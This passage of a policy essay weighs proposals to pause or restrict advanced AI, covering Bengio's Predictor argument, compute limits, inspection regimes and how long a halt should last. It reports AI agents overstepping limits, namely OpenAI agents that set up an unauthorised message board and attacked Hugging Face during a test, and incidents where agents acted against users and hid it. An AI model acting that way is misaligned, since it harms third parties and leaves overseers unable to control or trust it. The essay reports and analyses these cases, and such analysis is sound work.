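Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They group possible Predictors by how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of producing a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

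They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 dangerous turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. A real model's errors could easily be connected, since one mistaken belief about what harms a vulnerable person might produce all 10,000.

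Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly in practice. Researchers could prove that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove that *R* is small. The bound on *C* is an assumption, which Bengio and colleagues support by pointing out that training does not directly reward a Predictor for being dangerous. They acknowledge that consequence invariance is hard to verify from a model's behaviour, so an inspector would need to examine the training process.

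The system is still at an early stage. The July 2026 safety case states what the labelling of text must achieve but gives no finished method, and it leaves testing many of its assumptions to future work. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

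Much of Gwern's objection would still apply even if the Predictor were finished. Customers want work done, so somebody will attach it to a program that acts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety argument does not by itself cover larger agents built on the Predictor, though LawZero is researching them. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. The Predictor might also learn more slowly than its rivals, because it can't improve by trying things and seeing what happens.

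LawZero also wants the Predictor to supervise other companies' agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a supervisor weaker than the agent can't reliably catch every harmful request, and that an equally capable supervisor leaves little reason to use the untrusted agent. The second point holds only if the supervisor can do the agent's job, and a system that is excellent at predicting whether a software patch will cause harm may still be poor at writing patches.

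### What people would lose without agents

How much we would lose by giving up agents depends on how much they can do alone. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, METR had needed new tasks to keep up because most of the old ones took people eight hours or less.

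By Gwern's formula, if a person has to check every step and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a 27-hour job takes 2.7 hours of the person's time, however fast the model is. That tenfold saving supports the campaigners' claim that tools can deliver most of the benefits. But an unsupervised agent could take almost none of the person's time, so the advantage of agents over tools grows as agents become more reliable. Banning unsupervised agents would have sacrificed far less when models could manage only an hour's work, because people had to check them often anyway.

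The 27-hour figure probably overstates the loss in ordinary jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a recent hire. An employee who knew the code might finish much faster. A 50% success rate also means that somebody must check the result.

Large teams of agents would be harder to replace with tools. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, and one person needed a minute to approve each hour of an agent's work, the approvals would take that person more than seven working years. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, says OpenAI took up the method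 after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents needed more human help than it first appears, but people still could not have supervised each step in 88 hours.

A ban on autonomous action would have stopped this work, but a rule based on controllability might have allowed it, because agents searching for a proof need little contact with the outside world, and a computer can check the result.

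Specialised systems could make up for some of the loss. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. They are the sort of system Tegmark had in mind, because the company can measure how often they fail. In November, however, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure. They also drive themselves, so a ban on all autonomous action would give up this benefit too. The campaigners' case that little would be lost is therefore much stronger if they want AI to be narrow or under human control than if they want to forbid autonomy.

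### What it costs to keep them

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 is the clearest evidence on the other side. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills, without internet access. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's finding that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission.

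These agents' permissions gave them very limited means of acting on the world, and a regulator who judged them by those permissions would have concluded that they could not attack another company. With systems this capable, a list of what an AI may do is no longer good evidence of what it can do, which weakens any test based on autonomous action. The incident also weakens claims of proven control. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

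The agents' persistence was a major cause of the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many of the agents already had the right answer but mistakenly believed the grader would require more, so they went on for days without improving their scores. A company wants an agent that keeps trying when a 27-hour job goes wrong, but the same persistence led these agents to break into other people's computers when their task looked impossible.

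OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and a research model that it had not released was mainly responsible, so the attack is weaker evidence about the agents that customers use. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in May, in a report to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed. Agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some had tried to hide what they had done. The count doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because these companies' agents carry out a huge number of tasks.

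OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and wants to respond with better alignment, stronger isolation and safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. It also expects other companies' models, including ones anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If they do, a country that had given up agents might still have to defend itself against them, and human defenders could be too slow. Bengio thinks the misbehaviour comes from how companies train their models, and expects it to become more severe as the models grow more capable unless companies change that training.

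## Whether the restriction can be enforced

A country that gives up autonomous AI will want to know that its rivals have done the same. It can't find out by looking for the software, which anyone can easily copy and send across a border, so most of the enforcement plans start with hardware. Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Frontier developers train their models on thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of companies design and make almost all of them.

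Regulators can also measure computation early enough to act. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be better to limit what an AI can do. But nobody knows what a model can do until after it is trained, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting, and inspectors can check that estimate from outside.

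### The limits in each plan

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the computation behind a model's output. If a company trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the large model's training counts too. He would also limit the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. Companies would have to report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of a thousand H100s.

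*A Narrow Path* relies on licences, and uses computation to decide who needs one. A later ControlAI briefing for lawmakers proposes requiring a licence for any cloud provider or data centre above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about a hundred H100s). Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

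MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets much lower limits. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored building.

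### Why MIRI's limits are stricter

MIRI's cap on training is a thousandth of Aguirre's, partly because they have different purposes. Aguirre's is mainly a backstop against superintelligence. MIRI wants AI development to stop before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research, and nobody knows how much computation that takes. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right decision is to brake.

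The fog argument supports a low limit but doesn't determine the number, since it would justify 10²² FLOP just as well. MIRI gets 10²⁴ by setting the limit slightly below the compute used to train the strong models of 2025, which it doesn't consider dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a training run at MIRI's limit would have cost around a million dollars.

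MIRI also allows for the agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft. It cites research showing that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, two years after the draft, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken about nine times as much computation when the draft was written. MIRI adds that progress has recently looked faster.

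The strict limit would affect ordinary users little at first, because they could keep using the models already above it, which numbered between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. But they would not get the better models that companies would otherwise have trained. The technical body that runs the agreement could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

### How inspectors would work

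MIRI's draft has the most detailed procedure. Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters, move them into declared facilities if necessary, and register the chips. Companies could still own the chips. Governments could find undeclared clusters through sales records, electricity consumption and interviews with data centre technicians. MIRI thinks 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find, and 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

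Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared building. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

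Once the chips are in place, inspectors have to find out what they are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a company run models for customers but not train large ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

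A developer who wanted to train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit all the code and data beforehand. Inspectors from both the US and China would have to be in the building and approve the run in writing. They would allow only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. A violation could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or military attacks on the hardware involved.

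Aguirre hopes to do more of this remotely. Many phones already contain a secret key that lets the maker lock them if they are stolen, and AI chips could use similar keys to prove their identity. A chip that answers a signal within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, because nothing travels faster than light. The chips could also be built to connect only to approved chips, or to stop after a certain amount of work until a regulator renewed their permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines caps in the hardware with chip tracing and licences.

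This would be far less intrusive than putting foreign inspectors in data centres, but it may not be ready. Aguirre says that current chips can support a first version. MIRI thinks their security is too weak to stop a government that wants to cheat, and expects a robust version to take another two to five years to develop. An owner could also decline to install the new software. If MIRI is right, an agreement signed soon would depend on inspectors visiting data centres, at least at first.

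### How long a small hidden cluster would need

Suppose someone keeps 16 H100s in a basement, just few enough to escape registration, and tries to train an illegal model. At the low numerical precision that developers often use for training, each chip can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieve half of that, the cluster performs 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing each limit by this speed gives the time needed to reach it.

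| Limit | What it does | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI requires approval | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI forbids further training of an existing model | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI forbids training a new model | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI requires a guarantee of safety; Aguirre requires a report | 20 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre forbids the model | 2,000 years |

The calculation assumes that the chips never break down, that nobody replaces them with faster ones, and that the model fits in their memory. MIRI uses the same speed and also gets two years for its main limit. It thinks a run that long would be impractical for someone cheating and might be detected.

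Now suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third each year. Suppose also that the owner learns of every improvement at once but can't change methods after training begins. If the owner starts a year after the agreement takes effect, matching a model that originally took 10²⁴ FLOP takes 244 days. Starting after two years, it takes 81 days, and after three years, 27. After a little over four years, matching the model takes 10²² FLOP and about a week, and the owner no longer needs anybody's approval. A cheating owner who waits about nine months for better methods finishes roughly four months earlier than one who starts immediately.

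A larger hidden cluster of a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and MIRI isn't sure that inspectors could find one that size. It also concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. The agreement can therefore work despite some cheating by hobbyists, but it depends on catching anyone who assembles several hundred chips and on stopping training methods from improving.

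### Banning research

MIRI would use the law to stop the methods from improving. It would bar researchers from making general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training across hidden sites, or designing more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defends them as unavoidable. If governments limited only computation, better methods would make up for the limit, and governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

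Governments could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, putting auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. MIRI estimates that the leading companies had around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential. A government could plausibly track that many people. But tens of thousands attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. MIRI admits that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with common hardware might escape notice.

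The historical precedents are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech. The United States also classed cryptography as a weapon to limit its spread, but stopped in 1996. MIRI cites the cryptography controls as evidence that governments can restrict software research, though they are better evidence of how hard such a restriction is to maintain once businesses need the technology.

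More encouragingly, the West paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work after the Cold War, and AI researchers might accept a similar offer. But none of these programmes had to restrict software that could do the research itself. MIRI warns that the ban will be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research become widespread. A hidden data centre could then run the equivalent of a few thousand researchers, so keeping track of human experts wouldn't help much.

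Aguirre doesn't propose a general research ban, and he accepts that his cap will become ineffective sooner without one. He cites a study that found the computation needed for a given score on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved as quickly, he says, a cap "would not be a useful one for very long". An international agency could keep lowering the cap, and he argues that even a temporary one would provide valuable time.

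### Computation after training

A limit on training also does not cover the gains from letting a finished model compute for longer, or from connecting several models to each other and to ordinary software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that, because of these gains, rules based on a model's characteristics, such as its training computation, could quickly go out of date.

Aguirre's speed limit is a partial reply. It applies to a whole system of connected models, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting the work among many agents. But the limit is high enough that a system could run at full legal speed for 116 days before reaching the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours could together have run at that speed the whole time and used only about 3% of the cap.

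MIRI's proposed agreement would limit further training of old models but would not similarly limit their use. In 2025, MIRI judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up research towards superintelligence much, whatever people asked them to do. It said the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation might deteriorate if they waited. Governments have since waited, and AI now does much of the work of building its successors.

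### Secret projects and open defection

A government has far more ways to hide a project than a private individual does. It could divert chips before inspectors count them, or run the project at a military site. MIRI's proposed agreement would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive military facilities and rely more on automated checks there. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but a secret project is also most likely to be at these facilities.

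MIRI replies that a serious project needs many chips, a lot of electricity and many people, any of whom might reveal it. It proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and expects American and Chinese intelligence agencies to keep watching each other anyway. Nuclear inspectors have had some success with similar methods, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread. MIRI itself cites these failures, and says that even one such failure would be too many with superintelligence.

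Another weakness is that the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own territory. The council that approves these inspections would begin with those two countries as its only members and would decide by consensus. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious and might make the other country withdraw, which is some deterrent, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

Open defection would be faster. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's training limit in under three hours and Aguirre's in about four months. It wouldn't necessarily have built a superintelligence by then, but other countries would have little time to respond. MIRI acknowledges the problem. If the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but MIRI would keep the chips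 so that people can go on using existing AI. It relies on monitoring and political will to make up for the shorter warning.

That trust is reasonable for a small country, which the two powers could cut off from chips or threaten with force. It is much harder to justify for the powers themselves, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The agreement would last only as long as both governments feared superintelligence more than they feared falling behind. Tegmark argues for the ban on the grounds that no country can win the race, and enforcement would also depend on both governments believing this.

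### Two critiques of A Narrow Path

In June 2025 the research organisation Apart Research hosted a contest to find weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. One contestant, Gideon Daniel Giftson, reviewed six of the plan's policies in an entry summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. He found vague definitions, technically unsound rules about AI capabilities, an unfair licensing system and too few reasons for countries to join. He proposed supervising chips from the moment of manufacture, which became part of MIRI's draft that November. He also wanted a moratorium on general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it. Even with these changes, he didn't think the plan could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

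Another participant in an Apart Research contest asked how the plan would work in China. ControlAI wants national regulators to be independent of politicians and able to shut down training runs and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators are rarely that independent, and local officials often protect businesses that bring growth and prestige. In the early years of a national campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI company with similar local protection might train several models below the limit and merge them. Aguirre's accounting would add their computation together, but only if the company declared all of them.

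The participant didn't rule out that China could keep an agreement. International inspectors already work alongside Chinese agencies in civil nuclear power, and an AI treaty could copy that arrangement by requiring competent, verifiable supervision instead of political independence. The participant worried more that China would have less to lose by breaking the agreement once it could make its own advanced chips. This is a reason to negotiate early, while both countries still depend on a shared supply chain.

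### Belrose's warning in 2023

Nora Belrose, who then led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, went further in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023). She argued that even a pause that governments managed to impose would make a catastrophe more likely. Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so AI capabilities would jump when it ended. AI development would also move underground or to countries with looser rules, where less careful people would do it.

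She was considering a pause in the United States, Britain and the European Union, because she didn't think a worldwide one was realistic. Nobody has imposed either kind, so her predictions about the consequences remain untested. Developers have instead trained models far stronger than GPT-4, and safety researchers have learned things from them that they could not have learned from GPT-4.

Belrose was also optimistic about alignment, partly because researchers can inspect and adjust every number inside a model, which they can't do with a human brain. That optimism has held up less well. By July 2026 researchers had worked with stronger models for three years, and OpenAI's agents still broke into another company.

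The later plans respond to most of her objections. PauseAI rejects a pause by one country, and MIRI would restrict research on chips and algorithms as well as training, so that both improve less during the halt. But each of these requirements makes the agreement harder to negotiate and enforce. Her objection to a pause by one country still applies to proposals like Lifland's, in which the United States pauses first and negotiates afterwards. MIRI's staff estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

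### Whether tools are harder to police than a pause

To enforce a pause, inspectors have to watch a limited number of large clusters and check that nobody trains a stronger model on them. A tool-only rule also requires someone to watch what people do with existing models. Counting the FLOP used in training shows how big the run was, but not whether customers will use the model to answer questions or to run a business unsupervised.

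A ban on running existing models as agents would be much harder to enforce. MIRI says that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI is far easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. The short loop that turns a text model into an agent needs almost no computing power, and the model may not need much either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, has around 120 billion parameters. Even at a full byte each, they would take up 120 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the memory in 16 H100s. Under MIRI's draft, anyone who had downloaded the model could legally run it as an agent on unregistered hardware. A regulator trying to forbid that would have to search private computers.

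Aguirre avoids some of this problem by counting a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks without much supervision, or if someone could readily make it do so. A system that is also strongly general and intelligent would need approval before training, and any system above his computation caps would be forbidden. Regulators could therefore deal with the developer instead of policing each user. But he concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily make autonomous. Applied strictly, his test would count many models as strongly autonomous even though their makers call them tools.

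A tool-only rule is easier to enforce against companies that sell agents openly. They advertise, send invoices and have offices, and the US government has already made one of them suspend its models for several weeks. Most people would probably stop using unsupervised agents if no reputable company sold them. Enforcement against these companies might be enough to protect jobs, or to keep agents out of banks and hospitals. It wouldn't stop a secret project. To do that, both policies need the same limits on chips and training.

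As models improve, the pause is losing part of its advantage over a tool-only rule, because a pause that began now would need much of the intrusive monitoring that a tool-only rule needs from the start. MIRI warned in 2025 that once an AI can do a substantial share of AI research, governments will have to control how people use it as well as what they train. Governments would then have to monitor the work inside data centres, which companies find difficult even on their own machines. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

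## How long the restriction should last

Governments would probably accept inspectors in their data centres more readily for a few years than forever. The slogan "ban superintelligence" doesn't specify how long the ban would last. People who repeat it may want a permanent ban, a ban until scientists can show superintelligence is safe and the public agrees to it, or a brief delay when extra time would help most.

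### Never, not yet, or slightly later

Few organised groups want a permanent restriction. The protest group Stop AI does, but PauseAI's charter rules out a permanent stop. Vinding writes in *Thoughts on AI pause* that the main motive for a pause is to let work on safety and governance catch up with AI's abilities. A pause with that purpose should end once that work has caught up.

Some demands are harder to classify as temporary or permanent. In November, Geoff Ralston, a former head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, begged frontier developers to stop. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks for clear evidence of safety before anyone builds AI that rapidly improves itself, and wants specialised models such as AlphaFold in the meantime. That sounds like a temporary restriction. But he also compares people facing such an AI to chimpanzees facing people, and it is hard to imagine what evidence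 would reassure someone who takes that comparison literally.

A restriction that lasts until safety is proven can become permanent if the proof never comes. One pause advocate said on a podcast that researchers might discover they can never establish safety in advance, in which case people might have to work on never developing superintelligence. The Superintelligence Statement also requires strong public buy-in before its ban is lifted, so continued public opposition could make the ban permanent even after scientists were satisfied.

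People who want a short delay often tie its end to a condition other than safety. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one frontier developer stop its capability research, on terms it sets itself, and move those staff to alignment and products. The developer would resume training if nobody else stopped.

| Proposal | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|
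| Stop AI | Nothing |
| Superintelligence Statement | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| PauseAI's treaty | Sufficient assurance of safety, with no fixed date |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years without superintelligence, then powerful AI under human control |
| 2023 pause letter | At least six months |
| Irving's pause | Rivals failing to join it |
| Amodei's waiting period | Perhaps 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |

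*A Narrow Path* combines a period with a condition, since the calendar alone would not make superintelligence safe in the twenty-first year.

### Why some people who fear superintelligence still want it

Nate Soares now leads MIRI, which proposes the strictest halt of any major group. But he called permanently giving up superintelligence a catastrophically bad idea in a 2022 essay, which Rob Bensinger expanded from Soares's draft and their conversations. Soares expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to destroy nearly everything of value. He also thinks one with the right goals is humanity's best chance of an extraordinarily good future, because greater intelligence helps with almost every other problem. He guesses that a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse.

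As part of his argument, Soares imagines that something magically prevents humanity from ever building superintelligence. He gives a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower us and a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens would. In the remaining 20%, people would keep control of their part of the universe, but he thinks they would have to do slowly and with difficulty much of what a superintelligence could do easily. He calls the numbers rough and unstable.

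The argument about aliens supports building superintelligence eventually but gives almost no reason to hurry. Soares estimates that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away, so any meeting is probably very far in the future. Waiting 50 or even 500 years would hardly change the odds. Someone can therefore support an extremely strict halt and still regard a permanent one as a disaster.

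According to *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, people who work on AI safety and people who make AI more powerful mostly agree that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for reaching it. The essay says they disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be.

The essay compares AI safety researchers with people who work on energy. Some environmentalists want society to use much less energy. Others want plenty of it from solar or nuclear power, for example. A third group accepts fossil fuels and tries to make them cleaner, for instance by preventing pipeline spills. The writer thinks AI safety researchers resemble the people who prevent spills, which would explain why they often join or found AI companies.

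The writer would like AI to have more counterparts to the advocates of solar and nuclear power. These counterparts would pursue long life, clean energy and space travel directly and refuse to treat AGI as inevitable. People campaigning to keep AI to tools come close, though many still want superintelligence later. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, whereas nobody knows whether tools could do everything Soares wants from a superintelligence.

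### The fear that a halt will never end

People who want superintelligence eventually have a reason to worry about stopping now. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates, wolajacy (2026) warns in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

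By this account, AI progress depends on cheaper computation and growing investment. Investment needs momentum, so a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. AI would then advance only as computation got cheaper.

This explains why a restart might be slow, but not why it would never happen. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a $1 billion training run would cost about $1 million after 25 years. By then, developers would no longer need a boom to pay for it. The forecast assumes that chips keep improving without AI companies' money, and that no treaty stops this improvement, as MIRI's proposed treaty would.

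Barnett, a writer on AI and economics, fears that governments will regulate AI far more than they should. Another forum user asked whether anyone had considered the downsides of pausing early. This user believes humanity is already heading for extinction from other causes and needs new science to avoid it.

Katja Grace (2026), a co-founder of AI Impacts, answered worries of this kind in November in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She says the people around her treat concern about over-regulation as the sophisticated position, but she thinks the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which makes them another form of over-regulation.

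She also thinks AI development, once stopped, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people probably won't forget about it. People who refuse to stop now are also assuming that today's society can be trusted with the decision and later societies can't.

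Past restrictions offer evidence for both sides. In the 1970s, biologists replaced their moratorium on some genetic engineering with safety rules within two years. But the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than 50 years, which is longer than a generation, though far from permanent.

It is also awkward to argue both that nobody can enforce a halt and that it will last forever. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks that better algorithms could limit how long countries can restrain AI development. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. If he is right, a halt is more likely to end too soon than too late.

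The main exception would be a regime powerful enough to stop everyone indefinitely. Soares writes that if humanity went without superintelligence forever, he would suspect a permanent dictatorship. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Grace's claim about badly designed rules does not cover these dangers, because they go beyond slower progress. The chance of a restart depends partly on who controls the off switch, and a supporter of a halt could reasonably insist that no single government control it.

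### What Grace's argument assumes

Suppose a good future with safe superintelligence is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if development continues now, *p′* the risk if it resumes after a halt, *s* the chance that a halt becomes permanent, and *f* the value of a future in which nobody ever builds superintelligence.

Continuing is then worth 1 − *p*, and halting is worth (1 − *s*)(1 − *p′*) + *sf*. As long as *f* is less than 1 − *p′*, halting is better when

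*s* < (*p* − *p′*) / (1 − *p′* − *f*).

| Risk now | Risk after a halt | Value of never building it | Halt if the chance of permanence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 0.01 | 17% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.5 | 38% |
| 25% | 20% | 0.01 | 6% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |

The 25% is the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from a February 2026 survey of 59 people who work on such risks. The other figures are only illustrations. The 0.01 reflects Soares's belief that a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse.

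In the top row, Grace would be right even if there were a one-in-six chance that development never restarted. Her argument depends on the risk being substantial and the halt reducing it a good deal. If researchers learn little during the halt, as in the third row, people who value superintelligence highly have to be fairly sure that the halt will end. Someone who thinks the risk is only 2% has to be almost certain that it will.

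Her two claims also depend on each other. If Soares is right about the value of superintelligence, a permanent halt would lose nearly as much as extinction, so little is at stake in over-regulating only if a restart is likely. Someone who thinks people could do very well without superintelligence doesn't have to assume a restart. If never building it is worth 0.9 in the top row, a permanent halt is as good as a temporary one.

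In the calculation, losing control to AI has a value of 0. Barnett rejects this because he thinks AIs whose goals differ from ours will probably be conscious and share many human concepts, and he is happy to give them some control of the future. If an AI takeover had a value of 0.8, halting in the top row would make sense only if the chance of the halt becoming permanent were below about 3%.

It also leaves out people who would die during the wait. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. If a safe superintelligence could immediately prevent all of these deaths, about 15% of people now living would die because of a 20-year delay. Someone who cared only about people alive today should therefore support a 20-year halt only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 15 percentage points. That equals the entire reduction in the top row, before allowing for any chance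 that the halt never ends. The case for a long halt is much stronger for people who also care about future generations, although they lose the most if it becomes permanent.

### What a poll of 39 people can show

In August 2025, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) asked Effective Altruism Forum users to place themselves on a scale of 21 policies, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Of the 39 who voted, 13% wanted humanity never to build AGI and 26% wanted some form of pause now. Another 21% wanted a pause after a particular event or threshold, 31% wanted some other regulation, 5% were neutral, and 5% wanted to speed up AI at a safer American laboratory.

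The 13% who chose "never" were five of 39 voters. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about 6% to 27%. But the voters volunteered, and people with strong opinions about AI had more reason to take part. One critic complained that they included no large donors and nobody from the movement's main institutions. Each voter could also mark only one place on the scale, so someone who wanted to pause now and ban AI agents later had to compromise. Denkenberger warned about both the sample and this kind of averaging.

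A companion poll on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, let people vote on each policy separately, though with only about 30 voters it is no more representative. Banning AI agents had almost no support. A global pause now was the most popular policy, but voters strongly opposed never building AGI, so at least some people want a halt and would be unhappy if it became permanent.

### Allies who want different futures

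People who want the restriction to end eventually can campaign with those who want it to be permanent, because both want to stop the next training run. A statement with no end date helps, since signatories don't have to say what they hope will happen decades from now. Soares, for example, could sign the Superintelligence Statement alongside evangelical leaders, who may not share his hope of exploring the galaxies with artificial minds.

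The drawback is that allies may know little about one another's aims. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety movement grew out of a mailing list whose members hoped for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe, and people working on policy now avoid such subjects partly to look less weird. A supporter who joined to protect ordinary human life might feel misled on learning that some leaders want a delay so that superintelligence can transform that life safely.

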